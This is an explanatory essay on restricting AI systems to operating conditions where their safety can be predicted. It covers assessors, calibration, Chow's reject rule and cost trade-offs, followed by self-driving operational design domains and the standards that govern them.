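# Deploying AI systems only under conditions where they are predictably safe

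## What does it mean to deploy an AI system only where it is predictably safe?

An AI system seldom works equally well in all conditions. A self-driving car that handles a dry motorway may misjudge a wet mountain road, and a language model may answer one question correctly and get a similar one wrong. An operator can try to fix these weaknesses, or can find out where they occur and use the system only where it works. Makers of self-driving cars already do the latter, and some researchers want the same policy for AI in general.

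In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues call it a key principle of safety to "deploy systems only under operating conditions where they can be predictably safe", meaning that the risk of a negative incident is low. The group, which includes José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, first posted the paper in 2023 and published the final version in January 2026. Under a rejection rule, the system does not take cases outside the safe conditions. In the paper's example, a passenger's car declines a route if the estimated risk is high or if the estimate is very uncertain.

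The risk has to be low, and somebody has to be able to know that it is low before the system starts. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. They care whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, and they don't accept a good explanation afterwards as a substitute. The preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made the rejection rule depend on "confidently" estimating when the probability of harm passes a threshold. The final version replaces "confidently" with "accurately", which is better because a confident estimate can be badly wrong.

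Engineers limited machines to conditions where they were predictably safe long before anyone applied the idea to AI. An aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely, and a pilot who leaves it can lose the aircraft even if nothing on board is broken. Reliability engineering, the study of how and how often equipment fails, includes the same restriction in its definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, for a given time, "under given conditions". A pump rated for clean water, for example, has no stated reliability for mud. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. In their account, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified envelope and documented evidence, and the evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially the same.

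From here on, an AI system's "operating conditions" are everything about the input, the surroundings, the users and the task that can affect whether the system works. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model then presents as current. A technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, yet no component seems to have failed when examined alone. Whether a system works can also depend on the person it serves. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner and who has been sick on winding roads before. A winding route that would suit someone else could make this passenger sick.

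### Conditional reliability and the average

Conditional reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, given stated operating conditions. (Reliability engineers also use the phrase for the probability that an item which has survived so far will survive a further stretch of time.) A single overall failure rate blends the conditional rates together, weighting each by how often its condition comes up:

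overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of use in that condition × failure rate in that condition)

Take a driving system, with invented numbers, that fails once in 10,000 trips in clear weather and once in 100 trips in fog.

| Share of trips in fog | Failures in clear weather, per million trips | Failures in fog, per million trips | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 | about 0.02% |
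| 20% | 80 | 2,000 | about 0.21% |
| None, because the operator excludes fog | 100 | 0 | 0.01% |

Two people could test the same system, one in a dry region and one on a foggy coast, and accurately measure failure rates that differ by a factor of ten. A passenger couldn't learn much from either rate about how safe tonight's trip will be.

The table also shows what the operator gives up by excluding fog. If 1% of trips are in fog, excluding them eliminates about half of all failures. If 20% are, the operator loses a fifth of its trips, and the failure rate on the rest drops to about a twentieth of what it was. Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is and how people travel when the car isn't available.

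All of this assumes that the operator can tell before a trip whether it will be foggy. If fog again affects 20% of trips and the forecast misses one foggy trip in ten, then 2 of every 82 trips the system accepts are foggy. The failure rate is about 0.034%, more than three times the rate with fog fully excluded. The system drives as well as before, and the extra failures come entirely from forecast errors, which is why so much of the literature on this subject is about forecast quality.

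Differences of this kind occur in the most advanced systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeeded without human help between 1 August and 18 October. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs, or watching for problems while a new model learns, and 25% for writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

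With those two rates, the formula gives a 68% success rate for a team whose requests are four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving code, and 36% for a team with the opposite mix. OpenAI had the same difficulty comparing months. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but the company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. The rise therefore can't be attributed to greater capability alone.

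These figures measure completed work rather than harm, and a failed attempt may waste only an hour if a reviewer catches it. Task type is also a coarse condition for deployment, because a researcher who knows that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs still can't tell which ones will fail.

### Predicting the result, and predicting the behaviour

The forecast should predict whether an outcome will be valid, which Zhou and colleagues define as acceptable by a chosen measure, such as correctness, absence of harm, fairness, energy use or response time. Someone has to choose the measure, and that choice determines what the forecast is useful for. If a car arrives undamaged but an hour late, the outcome is valid when measured by safety but not by punctuality, so a model trained to predict late arrivals could be useless for predicting crashes.

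It is possible to predict that a system's behaviour will be valid without predicting exactly what it will do. Nobody can list in advance every turn of the wheel on a drive across a city, partly because the movements of other drivers and pedestrians are close to random for the car's purposes. A passenger only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, and many sequences of steering and braking lead to a safe arrival. With systems that write or draw, surprise is often the reason for using them. Someone who could foresee every word of a wedding invitation would have little need for a model to write it, but users still want to know beforehand that the invitation will contain nothing offensive.

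An AI system's outputs can be easy to predict even when it is hard to predict whether they will be correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that is meant to sort customer complaints into five departments but sends every complaint to the fourth. They suppose that 15% of complaints belong there, so the program is right 15% of the time. To predict which complaints it will sort correctly, a forecaster would have to work out the right department for each one, which is the job the program was supposed to do.

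An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether another AI system will succeed on a given case. Zhou and colleagues describe it as estimating p(V | i, s, u), the probability of the outcome V given the instance i (such as a journey or a question), the system s and the user u. Developers train the assessor on past cases labelled by whether the outcome was acceptable. People can also make these forecasts, and so can the system itself if it reports how confident it is. The forecast may be made before the system runs, or after it has produced an output but before anyone acts on it, as when a filter checks a chatbot's answer. Judging a finished output is easier, but it is too late to keep a self-driving car out of fog it has already entered.

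Zhou and colleagues contrast this with Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal that requires models of how the system turns inputs into outputs, how those outputs change the world, and how good the resulting state is. An assessor skips the intermediate steps and predicts the verdict directly from the case, which takes less work. The weakness of any such shortcut seems to be that an assessor learns from recorded outcomes, which may include few serious harms.

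### Where the system may run

The operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the maker's written description of the operating conditions for which it specifically designed a system. The safety envelope is the set of conditions in which the predicted chance of harm stays below an accepted limit. Zhou and colleagues' formal version also caps the prediction's error. The maker can define the ODD too broadly or too narrowly. If the ODD includes conditions outside the safety envelope, the system will run where it is dangerous, while an ODD that leaves out much of the envelope denies people trips or answers that would have been safe.

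Rejecting a case means not letting the system handle it. A person or another system may handle it instead, or no one may. Suppose the operator in the fog example accepts at most one failure in 1,000 trips. Clear trips fail one time in 10,000, which is within the limit, but foggy trips fail one time in 100. If the operator knows only the average failure rate, it can't apply the limit to each kind of trip. In the region with 1% fog, the average is 0.02%, which is within the limit, so every foggy trip goes ahead at ten times the accepted risk. On the coast with 20% fog, the average is 0.21%, which is over the limit, so the operator grounds the whole fleet, even on clear days. Rejecting a trip also doesn't remove the risk if the passenger then drives through the fog in an old car, though the operator's failure rate will no longer include it.

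Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases it encounters in use. The formula separates two ways it can cause harm. First, the share of cases in each condition can change, as in an unusually foggy winter, while the failure rate in each condition stays the same. Excluding fog fully protects the operator against this. Second, the failure rate within an accepted condition can change, perhaps because a software update has altered how the car detects lane markings, or because testing never included low winter sun, which the rules count as clear weather. Excluding fog doesn't help in these cases, and the old figure of one in 10,000 is no longer true.

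### How good is the forecast?

An assessor can be good at calibration and poor at discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success, so about 90% of the trips to which a well-calibrated assessor gives a 90% chance succeed. Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank successes above failures. On the foggy coast, an assessor that gave every trip a 99.79% chance of success would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all, because foggy and clear trips would get the same score. Another assessor might give clear trips 60% and foggy trips 50%. Its percentages would be badly wrong, but it would rank the trips in a useful order, and an operator could reject the lowest-ranked trips first. A rejection rule with a fixed limit on risk needs both properties, because it compares the forecast probability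 with the limit.

The Brier score combines the two in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives 0.7 for heads every time has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming 0.9 instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as answering 0.5. No one can expect to score below 0.21 without information about the individual toss. That minimum reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no better model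 would remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information or a poor model, and more data or a better assessor can reduce it.

The Brier score needs careful reading when failures are rare. On the coast with 20% fog, an assessor that predicts certain success on every trip scores about 0.00208, while one that predicts the exact failure rates for clear weather and for fog scores about 0.00206. The scores are close because failures are so rare that almost every forecast of success is correct. With the second assessor, however, the operator can cut failures per trip to a twentieth by keeping the car out of fog, where the first assessor would always predict success.

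## Why prefer a predictable system to one that succeeds more often?

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their argument with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with a success rate of 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog. For two more, the result depends on both fog and how winding the road is. The last two fail in places that neither condition explains in any simple way. The success rate alone gives no reason to choose one system over another, but the owner of the car that fails on winding roads can use it only on straight ones. The owner of either of the last two faces, as far as anyone can tell, a 37.5% chance of failure on every trip.

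In its body, the paper concludes from this that more predictable systems are preferable "all else being equal", and the example of six cars with the same success rate supports this well. In its abstract, it makes the much stronger claim that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". The example can't support that claim, because none of the cars performs better than the others. To decide whether to accept a lower success rate in exchange for predictability, one has to compare systems with different success rates and judge how bad a failure would be.

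### What the argument assumes

The case for giving up some successes rests on four premises:

1. A failure costs more than a declined case.
2. The operator is free to decline cases.
3. Someone can tell, before any harm occurs, which cases the system will probably get wrong.
4. The system does well enough on the remaining cases, and there are enough of them, for it to be worth running.

If all four are true, a system with many failures in known places can be preferable to one with fewer failures that could happen anywhere. They aren't always true. A bad film recommendation is little worse for a viewer than no recommendation, so a streaming service may as well recommend something to everybody. An emergency call centre can't turn callers away, and software that declines difficult calls only passes them to a dispatcher. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a paper on models that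 may abstain, argues that in safety-critical uses, estimating when a model errs can be as important as its average performance, which is a more modest claim than Zhou and colleagues make.

### Measuring how predictable a system is

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any forecaster in a chosen family can reach:

Q(p, E, F) = minimum, over all p̂ in F, of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

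E is the mix of cases, each consisting of a task i, a system s and a user u. p is the true probability of each outcome, p̂ is a forecaster's estimate of p, and v is what actually happens. S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, and F is the family of forecasters. Q is the average loss of the best forecaster in F when all of them predict the same cases.

Q depends on the forecaster. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, predicts the first car's results well using only how winding the road is. For the cars whose results depend on both winding roads and fog, it needs both features, and even then it does poorly on the last two cars. Those two might still become predictable, since Zhou and colleagues point out in the preprint that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method finds the pattern.

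Q is a fair way to compare the six cars because a forecaster who knows only the average and says 62.5% every time gets the same Brier score for each, 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. A good forecaster could score zero if a car's failures depended entirely on the road, but could not beat 0.234 if the failures had no pattern.

The same framework gives a formal version of the safety envelope, which Zhou and colleagues call the validity envelope. It is the largest set of cases that meets two conditions:

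expected validity ≥ ω, and expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v) ≤ σ

Expected validity is the average success rate if each outcome counts as 1 or 0. The formula calculates it from the forecaster's own estimates, so a forecaster could meet the first condition by predicting success everywhere. The limit σ on the forecasting loss is meant to prevent this. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar approach in research on models that abstain, where developers either fix a target risk and maximise the share of cases the model handles, or fix that share and minimise the risk.

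Both conditions of the envelope are averages, so the envelope can include situations where the system is likely to fail. Suppose a car always fails on the 1% of its trips that cross a badly marked junction and always succeeds on the rest. The expected validity is 0.99, so the full set of trips passes with ω = 0.99. A forecaster who gives every trip a 0.99 chance of success has a Brier score of 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, so the set also passes with σ = 0.01. The envelope then includes the junction, although the car is certain to fail there.

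A better forecaster doesn't solve this. Someone who knew about the junction could predict every trip with zero loss, and the set would still pass because its average validity would still be 0.99. Since the envelope is the largest set that qualifies, it includes known failures whenever there are enough successes to balance them.

The obvious fix is to accept a case only if its own forecast reaches a threshold. Zhou and colleagues use such a rule elsewhere in the paper. It keeps the car away from the junction if the forecaster gives trips through the junction a forecast below the threshold. But if it forecasts 0.99 for every trip, the rule accepts the same trips as the limit on the average did.

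### How high should the threshold be?

The threshold follows from the cost of failure. Let a success be worth 1, let a failure cost c, and let a rejected case be worth 0. If the system succeeds with probability p, the expected value of running it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

The operator should run the system when its expected net benefit is at least zero. This holds when p ≥ c/(1 + c), where p is the probability of success and c is the harm from a failure divided by the benefit from a success. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95%, and at 99 times it is 99%.

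Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after the researcher who published it in the pattern recognition paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the operator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

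Near the threshold, however, small errors matter a great deal. Suppose c is 19 and an assessor forecasts a 96% success rate for a group of cases in which the system succeeds 93% of the time. The operator accepts them and loses 0.40 per case on average. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates, as they nearly always are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends separate thresholds for different classes of data, which can compensate for a model that is overconfident about some classes but not others.

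### Two systems compared

In an invented example, system A succeeds on 90% of cases, and nobody can find a pattern in its failures. System B succeeds on 99.5% of an identifiable 60% of cases and on 25.75% of the rest, or 70% overall. Each system's operator applies Chow's rule.

| Cost of a failure (c) | Threshold | Value of A per case | Value of B per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
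| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3.1 | 76% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0.54 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

When failures do little harm, A is better because it does more useful work. The two systems are equally valuable when the loss from a failure is about 3.1 times the gain from a success. Once this ratio, c, reaches 9, A is worth nothing. All its cases have the same 90% forecast, so the operator must accept them all or reject them all, and accepting them all at c = 19 would lose 1.00 per case. B's operator rejects the bad 40% and still gains 0.54. At c = 199, even B's good cases are no longer worth accepting. Predictability can therefore justify a drop of 20 percentage points in the success rate, but only over a certain range of c.

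B's advantage also depends heavily on how well the operator can recognise the good cases. If 5% of the accepted cases belong to the bad group, the success rate on accepted cases falls from 99.5% to about 95.8%, and at c = 19 the value of each accepted case falls from 0.90 to 0.16. If a little over 6% belong to the bad group, B's value also falls to zero.

Q, the measure of unpredictability, would be a poor guide to this choice. With the Brier score, A's Q is 0.09 and B's is about 0.079, so the two are nearly equal. A third system that failed at random on 2% of cases would have a Q of about 0.02, much lower than B's, only because its failures are rare. Q works for the six cars because they all have the same success rate. When success rates differ, the operator needs to know what each system is worth once it has rejected the cases below the threshold.

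Developers of language models mostly compare them as if c were zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses when it is unsure outscores an otherwise similar model that admits it doesn't know, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to build A. The paper proposes stating in each question that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, as under Chow's rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t.

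*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to follow thresholds like these. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model made about as many errors whatever target it was given. The paper traced this failure to a common training method that compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards, which usually removed the difference between a heavy penalty and a light one. It changed this step and capped the penalties. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model declined about 49% of questions, up from 19%, and was right on about 81% of those it answered, up from 68%. At the 90% target, its accuracy was still about nine points short, as one would expect if it judged its own chances of being right imperfectly.

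### Who handles the rejected cases?

So far we have assumed that a rejected case is worth zero, which is often false. A passenger without a ride may miss a hospital appointment, and a customer whose question the chatbot declines may wait an hour for a person. Hendrickx and colleagues note that researchers typically treat the penalty for rejection as constant even though it may vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty can differ for every case. A taxi company could then accept a slightly riskier trip at midnight, when there are no buses, than it would at noon.

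Often a person takes over the rejected case. Suppose that the person succeeds with probability q, and that successes and failures have the same value whoever is responsible. Running the system is then worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × c ≥ q − (1 − q) × c

which simplifies to p ≥ q. The cost of failure has disappeared. If somebody has to do the job anyway, the operator should simply use whichever is more likely to succeed, however bad a failure would be. If the person's time costs k per case, the threshold drops a little, to q − k/(1 + c).

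This can reverse the comparison between A and B. If people handle the 40% of cases that B rejects and succeed at rate q, the combined success rate is 59.7% + 0.4 × q. It beats A's 90% only if q is above about 76%. If q is lower, A is the better choice however harmful a failure is, even though its failures have no visible pattern. An operator who left human performance out of the calculation could switch off a system that was preventing harm.

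The relevant comparison is with how well people do on the rejected cases, which may be much worse than how well they do on average. Human drivers also find fog hard, for example, so the comparison is difficult to make from ordinary accident statistics, which mix foggy and clear trips.

Each further restriction also sacrifices more successes for every failure it prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) revisits Chow's analysis of the trade-off and finds that rejecting more cases reduces errors with diminishing returns. This happens because a sensible operator rejects the worst cases first. If those fail half the time, rejecting a hundred of them prevents 50 failures. Once the operator is rejecting cases that fail 1% of the time, rejecting a hundred prevents one failure and denies 99 people a service that would have worked. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe,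 an assessor that rejected only the cases most likely to fail avoided 46% of a language model's failures while losing 1.5% of its correct answers. Avoiding the other 54% would probably lose more correct answers per failure avoided.

I think the cost of restriction is the most serious objection to putting predictability ahead of performance.

 It applies even when the forecasts are perfect, because a correctly predicted failure still leaves somebody without a ride or an answer.

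### Predictable failure and useful surprise

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, as Zhou and colleagues concede. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which draws on a structured survey of experts, separates predictability from reliability for the same reason. Under Chow's rule, the operator of such a system would reject everything, so the system would be worthless. Predictability has value only through the cases that remain after rejection, so nobody should maximise it alone.

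Predictability is also easy to measure badly. In the complaint-sorting example, Zhou and colleagues define it as how often the best forecaster correctly says whether the program will be right. They assign a predictability of 0.20 to a program that picks one of the five departments at random. But that program is wrong 80% of the time, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would be correct 80% of the time. Under the paper's definition, the figure should therefore be at least 0.80, yet it would not help an operator decide which complaints to hand over.

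The Animal-AI Olympics, a real competition in which AI agents attempted navigation tasks, provides a less extreme example of the trade-off. An agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable when accuracy is plotted against predictability. But each agent is better on one of the two measures, so the plot alone can't settle the choice. It depends on how bad a failed task would be, as it did with A and B.

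People may object that they want generative systems to surprise them. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, link the apparent creativity of language models to theoretical and practical limits on predicting AI systems' output. The reply, as with the wedding invitation, is that only the validity of the output needs to be predictable. For a marketing speech, another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, that means predicting whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy the product.

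This reply is convincing where validity means avoiding a known harm, but less so where it means being good in a new way. A company can describe most offensive content beforehand and collect examples of it. But whether a speech will persuade people may depend on exactly what is new about it, so an assessor trained on older speeches could easily be wrong.

### Oversight, liability and trust

Zhou and colleagues also call predictability an essential precondition for human control, liability and trust. The argument about control is the strongest. A supervisor who can't tell which of A's cases will fail has to check all of them or none, while B's supervisor can concentrate on the bad 40%. A driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions may even make things worse if nobody can tell in time when those conditions begin. Predictability matters less when work is easy to check afterwards.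 For example, a programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let an agent try, and discard whatever fails.

The argument from liability is more mixed. Zhou and colleagues reason that liability applies when a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the test should be whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm. This standard is sensible because makers couldn't escape responsibility by declining to investigate. However, the source they quote in support is about the difficulty of proving causality. An injured passenger might show that a foggy mountain trip was foreseeably dangerous but still be unable to prove that the driving software caused the crash.

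The claim about trust is the weakest as it stands, because people often judge AI systems badly even when there is a pattern to find. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, one mistake on a question that seemed easy made participants distrust an AI system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. A predictable system makes well-founded trust possible. For example, a passenger could use the weather and the road to judge when to rely on a car. But somebody still has to give users a forecast they can understand.

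### Could better systems make forecasts unnecessary?

A system that never failed would need no assessor, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of unpredictability would be zero for such a system, because a forecaster could predict success every time. Even an imperfect system with no visible pattern in its failures would match B's value of 0.54 at c = 19 if it succeeded on 97.7% of cases. A developer who could raise A's success rate from 90% to 98% would do better to spend money on that than on looking for patterns that may not exist.

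The success rate a system needs depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failure does 999 times as much harm as a success does good (c = 999), the system is worth running only if it succeeds in more than 99.9% of cases. As systems improve, users may also give them harder work, which can raise the failure rate again.

A high average success rate doesn't help people in situations where the system always fails, such as passengers whose self-driving car can't handle a badly marked junction on their route. An operator can only rule out such consistent failures by studying where failures occur.

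## How do makers of self-driving cars define where a car may drive itself?

Once a maker knows where its car fails, it must set limits that engineers can test and the car can stay within. It writes these down as the car's operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a vocabulary of automated driving published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It mentions conditions such as weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road and traffic.

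J3016 also divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or constantly supervises while the car helps with steering and speed. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system needs a person to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, even when it can't finish the trip, but it drives itself only inside its ODD. Level 5 has no such limit. J3016 defines it as driving wherever a typical skilled driver reasonably could, so a Level 5 car doesn't have to drive on a flooded road.

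The level is a poor guide to how much a car can do. A shuttle that circles a car park at 10 km/h and a robotaxi that serves a whole city can both be Level 4. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may have a Level 3 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking, each with its own ODD.

### Writing down the conditions

ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, gives makers a common list of things to specify, divided into three categories. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as zones, lanes, junctions, tunnels and road works. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air such as fog or smoke, light, and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

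Here is a short ODD for an imaginary city robotaxi, with invented limits.

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Mapped city centre | Everywhere else | School streets, outside arrival and leaving times |
| Scenery | Roads | Paved streets | Motorways, unpaved roads | Tunnels, if the car can locate itself without satellites |
| Scenery | Road works | None | Sites missing from the day's map | Mapped sites, at up to 30 km/h |
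| Environment | Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour | Anything heavier | After dark, at up to 50 km/h |
| Environment | Snow and ice | None | All | None |
| Environment | Fog | Visibility above 200 m | Visibility below 100 m | Visibility of 100 to 200 m, at up to 40 km/h |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, lit streets at night | Unlit streets at night | None |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Marches and street festivals | Trams, where they have their own track |
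| Dynamic | The robotaxi | Up to 70 km/h | Towing | None |

The table doesn't list hail, so whether the robotaxi may drive in it depends on how one reads the table. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive ODD, which includes only what the maker has specified, from a permissive one, which includes everything the maker hasn't excluded. When it hails, the robotaxi stays in the depot under a restrictive ODD but goes out under a permissive one, possibly because nobody thought to exclude hail. The restrictive reading is the safer default, though it rules out some trips that would have gone well.

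### Why single limits are not enough

Rain and darkness are each acceptable at 70 km/h in this ODD, but together they bring the limit down to 50. The reason is that they do different things to the car. Rain lengthens the distance it needs to stop, and both rain and darkness shorten the distance at which it can detect a pedestrian. If the car takes half a second to react, then

stopping distance = speed × 0.5 + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

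with speed in metres per second. Suppose the car can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, and that testers have measured how far away it reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothes.

| Conditions | Detects a pedestrian at | Stops from 70 km/h in |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 80 m | 37 m |
| Dry, night | 50 m | 37 m |
| Rain, daylight | 65 m | 57 m |
| Rain, night | 35 m | 57 m |

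Rainy nights are the only condition in which the car needs more road to stop than it can see. The conditional entry sets the limit at 50 km/h because the car can stop from that speed in 31 m on a wet road. An engineer who tested the car only in daytime rain and on dry nights would have passed it both times and had no reason to add the entry.

Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten attributes with three values each give 30 single values, 405 pairs of values and 59,049 full combinations. Even the short table above gives one speed for rain at night and another for light fog, but none for rain and light fog together at night. It also doesn't show whether the lower of those two speeds would be low enough for that combination.

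### Leaving the ODD

Conditions also change during a trip, so a car has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD and respond. It can predict some exits from its map, such as the end of a motorway. Others, such as a fog bank or a stretch with no lane markings, may come with almost no warning. UN Regulation 157, a set of rules for Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, distinguishes between these planned and unplanned events. Before a planned event, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does nothing.

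Under Regulation 157, if a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, and then aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, it travels 167 m while waiting and 35 m while braking, or about 200 m in total. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 m. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but the car's camera can't detect fog around a bend early enough to give the same notice.

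A takeover also fails if the person isn't ready. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in autumn 2026 to the UN's newer, general rules on automated driving, which had already been adopted. One change would require the car to abandon the handover and stop if the user was still not properly engaged when time ran out. Another would require the user to be in a physical position to work the controls.

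A Level 4 system can't rely on a driver to take over, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, usually a stop, in which an automated vehicle ends a trip it can't continue. The UN's term is "mitigated risk condition", which may be more accurate, because a car stopped in a live traffic lane is still in some danger. In a paper for the same talks, the UK listed leaving the ODD as one reason for such a stop, alongside collisions, faults, remote termination and failed handovers.

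A robotaxi caught in heavy rain could stop in its lane, pull over at the kerb or continue slowly to a car park. The last two are usually better, but they involve more driving in conditions the car wasn't designed for. A sensible maker therefore has the car start looking for a place to stop before it reaches its limit, for example at 6 mm of rain per hour if the limit is 7.6 mm.

Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described draft Chinese rules in February that would require a car with an unresponsive driver to move out of the way of traffic before stopping. The final standard requires the car to be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Shanghai also requires companies testing driverless vehicles there to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*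 (2026).

### Finding and arguing about hazards

In the rainy-night example, the car is dangerous at 70 km/h although no part of it is broken. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, which arise because the design isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse the car in foreseeable ways. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

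| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Tests confirm that the car copes, as on a dry street by day | Engineers know that the car may cause harm, as on a rainy night at 70 km/h |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has considered the scenario | The car would cause harm, and nobody has considered the scenario |

The aim is to leave as little as possible in the two unsafe cells. Testing and road experience reveal unknown hazards. Engineers can then address these by improving the car, perhaps with a sensor that works better in the dark, or by restricting where and how it drives. The 50 km/h cap is a restriction that keeps the car slow enough to stop for pedestrians, even though the car detects them no better than before.

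Makers can't write an exclusion for a hazard that nobody has thought of, but a narrow ODD still gives some protection, because a car that stays on a few hundred mapped streets meets fewer kinds of situation than one that goes anywhere. Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual practice as cutting off the "long tail" of increasingly unlikely situations at the point where the hazards left out are improbable enough. That requires estimating the danger in situations that nobody has examined, and I don't see how a maker could be very confident of such an estimate before the car has driven a great deal.

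UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the US standards organisation UL, requires the maker to set out its reasoning in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For our robotaxi, one claim might be that the car can stop for any pedestrian on a rainy night. The evidence would be the measured braking and detection distances, and the argument would have to explain why they hold for worn tyres, dirty cameras and pedestrians who step out from behind a van.

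UL 4600 lists many topics that the maker has to address or justify leaving out, but it sets no fixed tests or pass marks. The topics include how completely the maker has described the operational design domain (ODD), what the car does when it leaves the ODD, and how the maker will find out that conditions have changed since testing. An independent assessor has to examine the safety case, and the maker has to keep measuring on the road whether its claims hold. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor, who has to notice anything relevant that the maker missed.

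### An ODD that software can read

Most ODDs are written in prose, which a simulator can't use directly and two engineers may interpret differently. Skoglund and colleagues encoded the ISO 34503 taxonomy in Pkl, Apple's language for writing software configurations. Each of the taxonomy's three branches becomes a template, and an engineer fills in the templates to describe a particular ODD.

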